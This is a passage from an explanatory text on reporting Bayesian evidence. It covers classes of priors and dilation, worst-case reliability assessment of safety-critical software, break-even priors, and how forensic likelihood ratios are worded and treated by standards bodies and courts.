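The density ratio class is the easiest to update, because a likelihood ratio multiplies both ends of a range of odds. The factor of 2 before the tosses is still a factor of 2 afterwards. But this class can't be used to detect a forgotten hypothesis, because a hypothesis with zero probability in the original prior has zero probability under every prior in the class. After one head and nine tails, the probability of "fair" would range from 99.85% to 99.96%, which gives no indication that the coin might be biased towards tails.

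The last row reaches 100% because a prior in that class can put the whole 20% on a coin that always lands heads, and two tails rule that coin out. Nobody who thought the coin might be biased would consider only that bias. Narrower intervals would exclude such priors, but they would require more beliefs from the reader.

The limits of a class of priors should come from evidence or from readers' actual opinions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how an assessor of self-driving software might set them. She takes the target failure rate from the engineering requirements, then decides how confident she is that the developers met it by reviewing test results and experience with comparable systems, preferably under a formal procedure for eliciting expert judgement. To justify a lower bound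 on the failure rate, she can cite benchmarks, such as a study that ran 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets and found that errors persisted. If she is unwilling to rule out a possibility, she should widen the class, and if several values are defensible, she should repeat the analysis with each.

If the class contains every prior from 0 to 100%, the posterior also runs from 0 to 100% for any finite LR, and the only robust conclusion is the direction in which the evidence shifts the probability. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives a general result of this kind. Conclusions are robust if the analyst varies a few features of the prior, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. When there are infinitely many possibilities, conclusions become brittle if the analyst fixes a few features and leaves everything else open. The row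 that reaches 100% in the table is a small example of this brittleness.

### When evidence widens the range

In the first example, priors that spanned 19 percentage points became posteriors that spanned 62. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) uses "dilation" for any case in which the posterior range over a class is wider than the prior range. The example fits that definition, but the widening is harmless. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. If it had not appeared, the same readers' posteriors would have been between 0.5% and 12%, closer together than their priors.

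*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) uses the word "dilation" only for cases in which the range of probabilities widens whatever the result. In an example from *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021), an event has a probability of exactly 1/2 under every prior in the class, but after a single observation its probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. This can happen with just two coins. One is fair, and the other has an unknown chance of heads, so the class includes every possible value for that chance. The probability that the two coins land the same way is 1/2, because the fair coin matches the other half the time however the other lands. If the fair coin is seen to land heads, the coins match only if the other coin also lands heads, which could have any probability. The range widens just as much if the fair coin lands tails.

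The readers lost no knowledge, because once the first coin has landed, a match depends only on the mystery coin, and the class never contained any information about that coin. If the mystery coin lands heads with probability p, the LR of "the fair coin landed heads" for a match is p/(1 − p), so the dilation comes from the readers' disagreement about the LR itself. When readers agree on the likelihoods, no experiment can widen their range under every possible outcome. A reporter who sees strict dilation should therefore look for a disagreement about the likelihoods and report it.

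*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* points out that there is more than one rule for updating a class of priors, and that one rule can cause dilation where another doesn't. It also describes the opposite effect, contraction, in which the range narrows whatever the result, and argues that this should be no less unsettling than dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* proposes putting probabilities on the probabilities, which it says effectively removes dilation at the highest level. That means choosing a prior over the mystery coin's bias after all, and readers may not share that prior.

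### The worst case in software safety

Engineers who certify safety software have developed a version of this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, that reports only one end of the range. The software in a nuclear plant's protection system or a self-driving car must fail so rarely that testers may never see a failure, and the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. Assessors can usually justify a few beliefs about the failure rate but not a complete prior distribution, so they consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the least favourable posterior.

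Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The program then completes 1,000 trials without a failure, and she wants to know how sure she can be that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior, the one that leaves her least sure, puts all its weight on two points. It puts 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate her belief allows, because a failure-free run is less probable there than at any lower rate. The remaining 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000, because among the rates that would make the claim false, that one makes a failure-free run most probable.

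| Weight | Failure rate | Probability of 1,000 successes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 | 0.814 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.037 |

The posterior is 0.814 divided by 0.851, or 95.7%. Every other prior that fits her belief gives a posterior at least that high, so "at least 95.7%" is a prior-robust conclusion for anyone who accepts the 90%. If she put the 10% on a rate of 1 in 100 instead, the posterior would be over 99.999%.

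The trials contribute a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 in the worst case, so the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Zhao and colleagues' results for self-driving cars show how large the prior's effect can be. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a much-cited RAND Corporation study, a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as that, with 95% confidence in the classical sense. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

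No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than her engineering goal. If she asks whether the program in the first example fails less often than once in 20,000 trials, the worst-case posterior probability is zero however many trials succeed, because all of her 90% prior probability might be on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

### What a single failure does

One failure can sharply lower the worst-case posterior. Suppose that one of the 1,000 trials fails and that the assessor allows failure rates as low as 1 in a million. The worst prior then has the 90% at that floor. A program that good would hardly ever fail in 1,000 trials, so the failure is strong evidence against it, and the worst-case posterior falls from 95.7% with no failures to 2.4%. If the 90% had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the posterior would be 69%. If she sets no floor, the worst case is zero, because the 90% can then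 sit at a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out.

The floor is therefore an important assumption. It also produces an odd result in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, which separates false alarms from missed hazards. An assessor who sets a floor only for the total failure rate must allow for the possibility that good software almost never fails in one of the two ways. If the software then fails in that way, her worst-case confidence drops to zero and no later run of successes restores it. If an assessor with the same beliefs knows that a failure occurred but not which type, later successes can restore her confidence. Less detailed data therefore appear to support a more confident claim. Salako and Muhammad call this dangerously optimistic, since discarding information has not made the software safer. Setting a floor for each type of failure allows confidence to recover in both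 cases.

Assuming that trials are independent can be just as misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study programs whose failures come in clusters. A bad program of this kind may pass a long series of tests because none of them reach the inputs on which it fails. If an assessor gives 1% belief to a program with a failure rate just over 1 in 1,000 whose trials all have the same outcome, and leaves 9% on one with independent trials, the worst-case posterior after 1,000 clean trials is 95.0%, instead of 95.7% when all trials are independent. It is 97.1% after 10,000 clean trials but only 38% after 50,000. By then, a program that fails once in 10,000 trials should have failed about five times, so the clean record begins to suggest that the tests are not independent.

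Zhao and colleagues find a similar reversal when a car moves to a new city. After 69 million miles without a death in the first city, an assessor who is 99% sure that the second is no more dangerous needs about 19 million more miles there. If she is only 80% sure, she needs about 170 million, far more than the 69 million that were enough in the first city. She had a direct belief about the car's safety in the first city, but for the second she has only a comparison with the first, and the worst prior places her 20% doubt about that comparison where it most increases the miles needed.

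It is also a mistake to find the worst prior for one question and reuse it for another. With 100 clean trials, the two-point prior from the table implies an average failure rate of 1.8 in 10,000. Another prior that fits the same 90% belief, but puts the remaining 10% at about 1 in 100, implies 4.9 in 10,000. The first prior is the worst for confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim, but not for the average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that such reuse always gives an optimistic answer.

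### Predicting future failures

Assessors often want to know whether the software will get through its next demands without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem in general for an assessor who has given a probability to each of several intervals of the failure rate. They compare the worst case with a 1997 calculation that used a uniform prior, in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to claim a 99% probability of surviving the next 46, about 90% for the next 500, or about 82% for the next 1,000.

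Salako and Muhammad then keep only a summary of the uniform prior: the probability it gives to rates below 1 in a million, between that and a second boundary, and above the second boundary. They try three values for the second boundary, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits the summary, the requirement is between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands without a failure, roughly ten times as many as under the full uniform prior. After a first failure, each further failure adds about 4,600 demands to the requirement for the 46-demand claim under the uniform prior, and about 24,000 in the worst case. So the 1997 figure was low mainly because of the exact shape of a prior that was meant to express ignorance.

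The worst case can also be zero. With only two intervals, a single failure makes it zero however many successes there are, because the prior can put the lower interval's weight on a perfect program, which the failure rules out, and the upper interval's weight on a program that nearly always fails. Even with three intervals, no number of successes after a failure will support the 46-demand claim at 99% if the second boundary is above about 2.2 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too pessimistic by saying that the method can only reflect the assessor's stated beliefs. To avoid this result, she needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

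They also distinguish conservatism from robustness. A robust analysis compares both ends of the range, and a small gap shows that the choice of prior matters little. A conservative analysis checks only whether the least favourable end is good enough. That suits a regulator who can refuse a licence, but a reader who wants to know what the evidence shows needs both ends. In the first example, reporting only "at least 9%" would leave out the upper end of 71%.

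### Break-even priors

A reporter doesn't have to choose a class at all. She can turn Bayes' rule round and calculate which prior would bring the evidence to a chosen threshold. If t is the threshold, the break-even prior has odds

prior odds = [t / (1 − t)] / LR

Anyone whose prior is higher ends above t, and anyone whose prior is lower ends below it.

| Threshold | LR = 10 | LR = 100 | LR = 1,000 |
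|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 95% | 66% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 9.0% |

Good proposed this in 1950. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, retell his example, in which a person who claims extrasensory perception guesses random digits. A run of n correct guesses has a probability of 1 if the power is real and 1 in 10<sup>n</sup> if it is luck, so the LR is 10<sup>n</sup>. After 20 correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on the power were above 10<sup>−20</sup> should think it more likely than luck. After three, anyone whose odds were below 1 in 1,000 should still favour luck. Believers and sceptics can both accept those statements without agreeing on a prior. But the statements compare the power only with luck. After 20 correct guesses, cheating is a far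 more plausible explanation than luck, and a report that left it out would be incomplete in the same way as a DNA report that ignores laboratory mistakes.

The method also works for the size of an effect, where the prior is a whole distribution. Held and colleagues apply it to seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. Together the trials gave an odds ratio for death of 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.82), so the drugs appeared to cut the odds of death by about a third. To challenge such a result, the analyst looks for a sceptical prior, a bell curve centred on no effect and just narrow enough that the 95% posterior interval reaches no effect. Here, 95% of that prior lies between odds ratios of about 0.88 and 1.14. A doctor who remains unconvinced must therefore have been almost sure before the trials that steroids could not cut the odds of death by more than 12%.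 She can compare that belief with what she knew about steroids at the time.

Some statisticians regard working backwards from a posterior to a prior as cheating, because it lets people pick the prior that gives the answer they want. This is a real danger if the analyst adopts the prior she has calculated. Held and colleagues reply that the method doesn't require her to adopt it, and that Bayes' rule only requires the prior, evidence and posterior to be consistent, whichever a person works out first. A reporter who gives a break-even prior is telling readers what they would have to believe beforehand to reach the conclusion, and they can reject that prior as absurd.

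Break-even priors also work well with a range of likelihood ratios. The glass fragment has LRs of 200 and 5,000 under two models, which give break-even priors of 8.7% and 0.4% for a 95% posterior. The choice of model therefore affects whether a juror reaches 95% only if the juror's prior is between those two figures.

### People who have to act

An obvious objection to this approach is that decisions require posterior probabilities. A judge must convict or acquit and a regulator must grant or refuse a licence, and neither can act on an answer that depends on an unspecified prior.

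Some decisions depend more on the prior than others. Bickel (2016), in *Reporting Bayes factors or probabilities to decision makers of unknown loss functions*, sets out the usual rule for deciding whether to act on a hypothesis. A person should act if the odds that the hypothesis is true are higher than the loss from acting when it is false divided by the loss from not acting when it is true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a machine has a dangerous fault, managers' priors run from 1% to 20%, and a test result has an LR of 10. Their posterior odds then run from 0.1 to 2.5. An unnecessary inspection costs a fiftieth as much as a missed fault, so the cost ratio is 0.02, which is below all of their posterior odds, and every manager should inspect. Scrapping a sound machine costs 19 times as much as keeping a faulty one, which is above all of their posterior odds, so none of them should scrap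 it yet. They disagree only about actions with a cost ratio between 0.1 and 2.5, so they may agree on what to do even if they disagree about whether the machine is probably faulty.

A manager who can't name her prior may still be able to use a break-even prior. For the inspection, it is 0.2%, so she only has to decide whether such faults occur in more than one machine in 500. If the break-even prior falls in the middle of the range she finds plausible, she needs a prior. A reporter who knows how common the fault is should then tell her, separately from the test result, so that she can see which part of the answer came from the test.

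Sometimes a decision maker wants a single number from a reporter who has only a range and doesn't know what the decision will be. Bickel treats this as a contest with an opponent who will try to discredit the report. He assumes that the unknown cost ratios follow a distribution that doesn't change when the units change or the two hypotheses swap places. The report that best limits the damage from the worst attack is then the geometric mean of the two ends of the range (the square root of their product). For the glass fragment, whose range is 200 to 5,000, that is 1,000.

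The formula can also be made more cautious. If κ measures how much worse it is to mislead someone into accepting the hypothesis than into rejecting it, the reported value is (low<sup>κ</sup> × high)<sup>1/(κ+1)</sup>. With κ = 3, the value for the fragment is about 450, and it approaches 200 as κ grows. Courts might want a high κ, while Bickel recommends κ = 1 for scientific reports.

The geometric mean uses only the two ends of the range, so one extreme model can move it a long way. Adding a third model with an LR of a million would raise the figure for the fragment from 1,000 to about 14,000, even if nobody thought the model likely. The 300 windows alone set no upper limit on the LR, which would make the geometric mean infinite. Averaging the probabilities under the two models gave 385. This average is less sensitive to an extreme model, but it requires the examiner to say how strongly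 she believes each of the two.

For the managers, Bickel's method gives odds of about 0.5 that the machine is faulty, or a probability of 33%. He shows that the result is the same whether the reporter combines the priors before or after updating them. Combining the managers' priors first gives a single prior of 4.8%, which evidence with an LR of 10 raises to the same 33%. The 33% therefore still depends on a prior, and the reporter should give the LR of 10 and the 4.8% prior along with it.

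## Wording the report: forensic standards, scales and court rulings

A forensic scientist who has worked out a likelihood ratio still has to explain it to a court. A complete statement gives the competing propositions, the background facts, the findings, the LR as a number or a phrase, and the data or judgement behind it. In the heroin case, where the examiner assigned an LR of 400 to Mr J's DNA on the bag, the statement might read:

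> The police told me that they arrested the three occupants of the car, and that Officer P then put on new gloves and picked up the bag. All three occupants deny handling it. The main DNA profile on the bag matches Mr J's. I considered two propositions: that Mr J handled the bag, and that another occupant did and Mr J's DNA reached it through Officer P. The DNA result is about 400 times as probable if the first proposition is true as if the second is. I relied on experiments about how DNA passes between people and objects, and on my judgement where the experiments did not match this case. My ratio could change if Mr J's DNA might have reached the bag in some other way. The ratio is not the probability that Mr J handled the bag, because that also depends on the other evidence.

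A faulty statement of the same findings might read:

> The DNA on the bag is consistent with Mr J having handled it. It is 400 times more likely that he handled it than that he did not, which is strong scientific support for the prosecution.

The faulty version never mentions innocent transfer, which could be just as consistent with the DNA. Its second sentence turns a ratio about the DNA into odds about Mr J, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional. The odds would be 400 to 1 only if they had been even beforehand. One of three people threw the bag, so a court with no other evidence might start at 1 to 2 and reach 200 to 1, and here the error does little harm. If Mr J had been one of 100,000 people who could have handled the bag, the same LR would give odds of about 1 to 250, a probability of 0.4%. The faulty statement also gives no basis for the 400,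 so the defence can't challenge the weak step from glove to bag.

Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, recommend ending with a sentence about what the result does not mean, partly to stop translators from transposing the conditional. They also suggest an appendix that applies the LR to several priors. In their example, an examiner finds that the features of a disputed signature are ten times as probable if an unknown person signed as they are if Mr Jones did. The appendix gives the court the posterior probability of an unknown signatory for a low, an even and a high prior. The examiner's LR for Mr Jones was 0.1, but Marquis and colleagues swap the propositions in such cases because readers find ratios below 1 hard to follow.

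### What the official texts require

ENFSI expects a likelihood ratio (LR) whenever a court uses forensic science to choose between rival accounts. Champod and colleagues stress that reports in such cases "shall" follow the principles of ENFSI's guideline. ENFSI leaves verbal scales optional. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (2015), which helped to draft the guideline, notes in *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* that it had used LRs throughout the institute since 2010.

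Part 4 of the international standard ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers interpretation, and part 5 covers the report. Part 4 recognises four types of opinion: likelihood ratios, categorical opinions, explanations and estimations. It lets examiners express an opinion in numbers, in words or categorically, and gives examples of opinion scales in an annex that is for information only.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) sorts expert interpretation into four categories. An investigative opinion offers possible explanations, such as ways DNA could have reached a bag, without weighing them. An analytical opinion answers a question that a test can settle, such as whether a powder contains heroin and how much. A categorical opinion rules out a source, or classifies something when no plausible alternative remains. Only an evaluative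 opinion compares propositions and leads to a likelihood ratio. Examiners can also report facts, but the regulator warns that "I found none of the material" is a fact while "none of the material was present" may not be.

The regulator prefers a calculated number for evaluative opinions, but the form depends on the data.

| Basis of the probabilities | How the examiner reports the LR |
|---|---|
| A relevant, good and large enough dataset | A number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more and one if it is less |
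| Limited data that another expert can inspect | An order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", and a phrase from a scale |
| Experience alone | A phrase, with a warning that experts with other experience may disagree |

If an examiner combines several kinds of basis, the least precise one determines the form in which the LR is reported. The examiner in the heroin case relied on a few experiments and a good deal of judgement, so under these rules the report should give nothing more precise than "between one hundred and one thousand times", rather than 400. The regulator also wants examiners to assess whether the range of expert opinion on a question is narrow, medium or broad. That would have helped with the glass fragment whose LR was 200 under one model and 5,000 under another, because the examiner would have had to disclose that reasonable experts could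 disagree.

The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM, 2025), which represents laboratories in the United States and Canada and advises the FBI on quality standards, has the strictest rules on reporting numbers. Its April 2025 guidelines require a laboratory that compares DNA profiles by LR to report the number, whichever proposition it favours. The laboratory may add a verbal description but must not report it alone. The only exception is that a laboratory may report an exclusion without a number if the LR is below a published threshold of 1/100 or less.

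SWGDAM also rejects "inconclusive zones", ranges around 1 in which some laboratories decline to report an LR. Laboratories have set these zones by testing people who did not contribute to a sample and finding the highest LR. In one mixture, the highest LR was 0.28 among 1,000 such profiles, 85 among 10,000 and 270,000 among a million. A laboratory that used this maximum as its limit would discard more evidence the more tests it ran, including evidence that favours the defendant. For the same reason, if three population databases give LRs of 4, 1 and 0.1, SWGDAM wants a laboratory that reports only one figure to report 0.1.

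Outside DNA analysis, many American examiners still report identifications. The US Department of Justice's approved wording, introduced in 2018, lets fingerprint and firearms examiners report a "source identification", an opinion that two marks came from the same source, but they may not claim to have excluded every other source. This conclusion is a posterior that depends on a prior the examiner doesn't state. If the comparison had an LR of a million and ten million people could have left the fingermark, the probability that the suspect left it would be only 9% before any other evidence. The British regulator also allows categorical opinions about source, but examiners must make clear that these are opinions and state how uncertain they are.

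### Verbal scales

A verbal scale matches ranges of LRs to phrases. The forensic scientist Ian Evett proposed one in 1987, based on a scale in Harold Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability*. The table gives the scale that Marquis and colleagues devised for the forensic institute at the University of Lausanne, with the equivalents from SWGDAM and the British regulator.

| LR | Lausanne: support for A rather than B | SWGDAM: support | Regulator: if A rather than B were true, the observations are |
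|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Null | Uninformative | No more probable |
| Over 1 to 10 | Weak or limited | Limited (from 2) | No more probable up to about 3, then slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | Limited | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Strong | Moderate | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very strong | Moderate | Very much more probable |
| Over 10,000 | Extremely strong | Strong, then very strong from a million | No phrase |

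An LR of 5,000 is "very strong" support in Lausanne and "moderate" support in an American DNA laboratory. Every scale also changes wording abruptly at its category boundaries. In Lausanne, 990 is "strong" and 1,010 is "very strong", although the evidence is practically the same, while 10,001 and a billion are both "extremely strong". The regulator tells experts to use judgement near a boundary, but this only shifts the point where the wording changes.

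Readers can't combine phrases either. Two independent findings that each give "moderate" support on the Lausanne scale have a combined LR between 100 and 10,000, so their combined support could be "strong" or "very strong". The regulator's lowest band is worse, because an LR of up to 3 counts as no help in choosing between the propositions. James's four heads and a tail had an LR of 2.5. Five independent findings of that strength have a combined LR of nearly 100, but an examiner who followed the scale would call each of them unhelpful.

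Readers may also use the phrases to compare one case with another. Marquis and colleagues worry that people will think "limited" evidence is useless and wait for something from the top of the scale, so they advise against printing the whole scale in a report. Whether an LR is enough depends on the prior, not on its place on the scale. SWGDAM and the regulator want the whole scale included so that readers can see where the phrase falls. If the report already gives the number, the scale adds little, and Marquis and colleagues have the better case.

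When a report gives no number, readers need the scale, but the regulator's advice for that case is hard to follow. Experts who rely on experience alone must choose a phrase from the table and provide the scale, yet the regulator says that nobody may infer an LR from the choice. The regulator's table puts "much more probable" next to "hundreds", and the regulator doesn't say what else the phrase could mean.

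The most serious risk is that readers will interpret the wording as a posterior probability. They can easily read "the results strongly support the prosecution proposition" as "the prosecution proposition is highly probable". Some scales encourage this by grading the propositions themselves, for instance from "probably" to "definitely" the same writer. A few of these scales openly assume even prior odds, but Marquis and colleagues object that the court should choose the prior.

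### *R v Adams* and Bayes' rule in the jury room

English courts have been wary of the reasoning behind these statements. In *R v Adams*, a man was tried for rape because his DNA matched the attacker's. According to *Appealing statistics* (Donnelly, 2007), the reported probability that an innocent person would match was 1 in 200 million, but the defendant did not fit the victim's description and she had not picked him out. Donnelly, a statistician, explained Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury so that they could weigh the match against the other evidence.

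Suppose 200,000 men could have committed the crime, and the victim's evidence is ten times as probable if the defendant is innocent as if he is guilty. The prior odds of guilt are then 1 to 200,000. The match raises them to 1,000 to 1, and the victim's evidence lowers them to 100 to 1, a 99% probability of guilt. If the match probability were 1 in 2 million instead, the final odds would be even. A juror who hears only that both match probabilities are tiny would probably not expect the difference to matter so much.

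In April 1996 the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal in *R v Adams* but condemned the use of Bayes' theorem, holding that it "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The court rejected the method again when Adams appealed a second time (Sallavaci, 2025, *Algorithms on Trial*).

The judges had good reason to object, because jurors would have had to estimate how often a victim fails to pick out her real attacker, and each juror could have chosen a different number. But jurors must combine the evidence even if they don't calculate, and proponents of Bayes' theorem argue that it only spells out how to do that consistently. Three months later, in *R v Doheny and Adams* (a different Adams), the same court ruled that the significance of DNA evidence "will depend critically upon what else is known about the suspect". Bayes' rule expresses that dependence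 through the prior odds. The court's objection applies strongly to asking jurors to multiply, but much less to showing them a table of results for several priors, as Marquis and colleagues propose.

### *R v T* and the footwear numbers

The next major ruling concerned the LR itself. In a murder trial, an expert compared marks at the scene with a pair of Nike trainers from the defendant's house. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012) quotes his conclusion that there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks. He reached it by multiplying four ratios. The sole pattern gave 5, because about a fifth of the relevant shoes had it, and the wear gave 2, because about half had similar wear. Size and damage together contributed a factor of 10, for a total of about 100.

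In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal ruled that a footwear examiner who goes beyond saying a shoe "could" or "could not have made the mark" must present the view as subjective and based on experience. The court said examiners should avoid the word "scientific" because it would suggest a precision that the field doesn't have.

The ruling angered forensic scientists. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a response in *Science & Justice*, warns that people could read the judgment as rejecting logical principles for interpreting evidence. Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement on the same principles. Another objection is that an expert who doesn't know enough to compare the probability of the marks under two propositions can't know enough to judge who made them.

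The court was right that "scientific" hid how rough the data were, and Sallavaci praises it for wanting to see how the expert had reached his ratio. But the numbers make such an opinion open to challenge. A lawyer who thinks that half of the relevant shoes, rather than a fifth, have the pattern can replace the 5 with a 2 and bring the total down to 40, which would be impossible if the expert had written only "moderate". According to an Open University course, in the real case other people could find a mistake in the expert's reasoning only because he had set it out.

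English courts soon softened the position. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) describes *R v South*, a burglary appeal from the following year. Under the ruling, an expert who avoids the word "scientific" may give the verbal equivalent of an LR whose precise value is uncertain, and may even give a personal opinion on whether the shoe made the mark, provided that it comes from experience and not from systematic data. This is backwards, because it gives experts more freedom when they have less evidence. By contrast, the regulator's 2026 guidance lists databases of footwear patterns among the data that examiners can use to assign probabilities, and it reserves phrases without numbers for experts who have no such data.

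### Paternity tests and the 50% prior

Paternity laboratories commonly report a posterior, called the "probability of paternity". They calculate a likelihood ratio, the paternity index, which compares how probable the child's DNA profile is if the tested man is the father with how probable it is if the father is an unrelated man chosen at random. They then combine this ratio with an assumed prior probability of 50% that the tested man is the father.

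The Connecticut Supreme Court's *State v. Skipper* (1994) dealt with this calculation in a criminal trial. A man was accused of sexually assaulting a girl who had become pregnant, and the state's expert gave a paternity index of 3,496 and a probability of paternity of 99.97%. A 10% prior would have given 99.7%, so the choice of prior made little difference here, though it matters much more when the evidence is weaker.

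| Paternity index | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 3,496 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

The top row matters in New York, where the law presumes that a man is the father if his probability of paternity is at least 95%. In *In re M. v. Marvin S.*, a family court let laboratories use the 50% prior even though the man had evidence of a fertility problem. If that evidence should have lowered his prior to 10%, an index of 19 would make him 68% likely to be the father, rather than 95%. He can still offer the evidence in rebuttal, but he has to overcome a presumption based on a 50% prior.

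Two possibilities aren't necessarily equally likely. A die either lands on six or doesn't, but the chance of a six is one in six. Experts nonetheless call a 50% prior probability of paternity neutral because it treats paternity and non-paternity as equally likely. A laboratory could avoid the problem by reporting the paternity index with a break-even prior. For an index of 100, anyone whose prior was above 16% should end with a posterior probability above 95%.

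In *Skipper*, the assumption was also circular, because the state had to prove that intercourse had taken place and its expert's figure started from a 50% chance that it had. The court ordered a new trial because the 99.97% figure was inconsistent with the presumption of innocence, but it did not object to the index. The New Jersey Supreme Court had been milder a year earlier in *State v. Spann*. It found the calculation wrongly admitted because the expert had not told the jury about the 50% prior, but left open whether a trial court could admit it after a full hearing.

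### Does a likelihood ratio presume guilt?

Some critics, mainly in the United States and Canada, now make the *Skipper* objection to the likelihood ratio itself. They argue that an LR means nothing to a jury without a prior probability of guilt. If jurors presume innocence, the critics say, that prior must be zero and no LR can raise it, while a prior above zero means the jurors have presumed some guilt before hearing the evidence. They also object that the analyst invents a theory for the defence by choosing the rival proposition. Sallavaci answers these critics in an article that discusses software for calculating LRs from mixed DNA samples.

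Sallavaci replies that the expert neither states nor needs a prior, because an LR leaves the prior to the court. The Connecticut court's complaint about the 99.97% probability therefore does not apply to the LR of 3,496. The software's propositions concern whether the defendant's DNA is in the mixture, not whether the defendant is guilty, since the DNA could be there innocently. The analyst can use the negation of the prosecution's proposition as the rival one, and the defendant need not offer any account. Sallavaci suggests dropping the labels "prosecution" and "defence" to avoid giving the wrong impression.

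The strongest part of the argument is its reply to the claim that the presumption of innocence requires a prior of zero. It can't, because a juror with a prior of exactly zero could never convict anyone, whatever the evidence. The presumption requires the state to prove its case and gives jurors no information about how often defendants turn out to be guilty. Sallavaci cites an alternative from the statisticians Aitken and Taroni, in which a juror who has not yet heard any evidence treats the defendant as no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime.

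Sallavaci is less consistent about the prior. In one passage, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start of a trial, which is the 50% prior that paternity laboratories use. In another, following Aitken and Taroni, everyone in the suspect population is equally likely to be guilty. With an LR of 3,496 and 100,000 possible culprits, the posterior probability is 99.97% under the 50% prior and 3.4% under the equal-chance prior. Only the equal-chance prior treats the defendant like everyone else, and a court that adopts it has to decide how many people could have committed the crime, usually without an answer from the DNA expert.

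## What readers make of a likelihood ratio

Even if an examiner words an LR exactly as the guidelines recommend, a juror may take it for the probability of guilt or give it almost no weight. Psychologists have tested lay readers since the 1990s, mostly with invented criminal cases. Most people's beliefs change far less than Bayes' rule implies, but the experiments don't show clearly why, or which wording would work better.

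### The prosecutor's fallacy

The faulty statement about Mr J's DNA was an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if a man is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence. Suppose 10,000 people could have left the DNA at a crime scene, and a partial profile from it matches a suspect. One unrelated person in 1,000 would also match, so the LR is 1,000. About ten of the other 9,999 people would match too, so if no other evidence singles the suspect out, the probability that the DNA is his is about 9%. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by telling the jury that there is only one chance in 1,000 that somebody else left the DNA, so it is 99.9% certain to be the suspect's.

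| People who could have left the DNA | Probability that it is the suspect's, LR = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The prosecutor's figure is right only in the first row, where the prior odds are even.

Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the match is worthless because ten other people would also match, even though the match has raised the probability that the DNA is the suspect's from 0.01% to 9%. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested people for both mistakes. Nearly two thirds of their participants accepted a version of the first, nearly half accepted the second, and 28% accepted both. On average, participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7.

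### Numbers, phrases and match probabilities

Thompson and Newman recruited 541 American adults online to read about a man accused of sexual assault. Participants first read that tests on DNA or a shoeprint from the victim's bathroom were inconclusive, then gave a verdict and estimated the chances of guilt. Next they read that the sample was consistent with the man, and they answered again. The expert described the strength of this finding in one of three ways: an LR of 100 or a million, a random-match probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, or the phrase "moderate support" or "very strong support". A random-match probability is the chance that a randomly chosen person or shoe would match.

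A participant's effective LR, the one they actually used, is their final odds divided by their initial odds. Someone who moves from odds of 1:2 to odds of 3:1 has used an LR of 6. About half the participants typed in their odds, and their median effective LR was only 1.5. The rest ticked a box on a scale whose steps were roughly factors of ten. Their average shift matched an LR of about 10 for the moderate evidence and about 100 for the very strong evidence.

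Some of this caution is reasonable, because the expert admitted under cross-examination that his figures ignored laboratory errors and the possibility that someone had planted the evidence. A juror might put the chance of a false match from a laboratory error at 1 in 100 and the chance of planted evidence at 1 in 1,000. By Thompson and Newman's formula, that juror should treat a reported LR of a million as about 91 and a reported LR of 100 as about 48, so the two reports are nearly equivalent for that juror.

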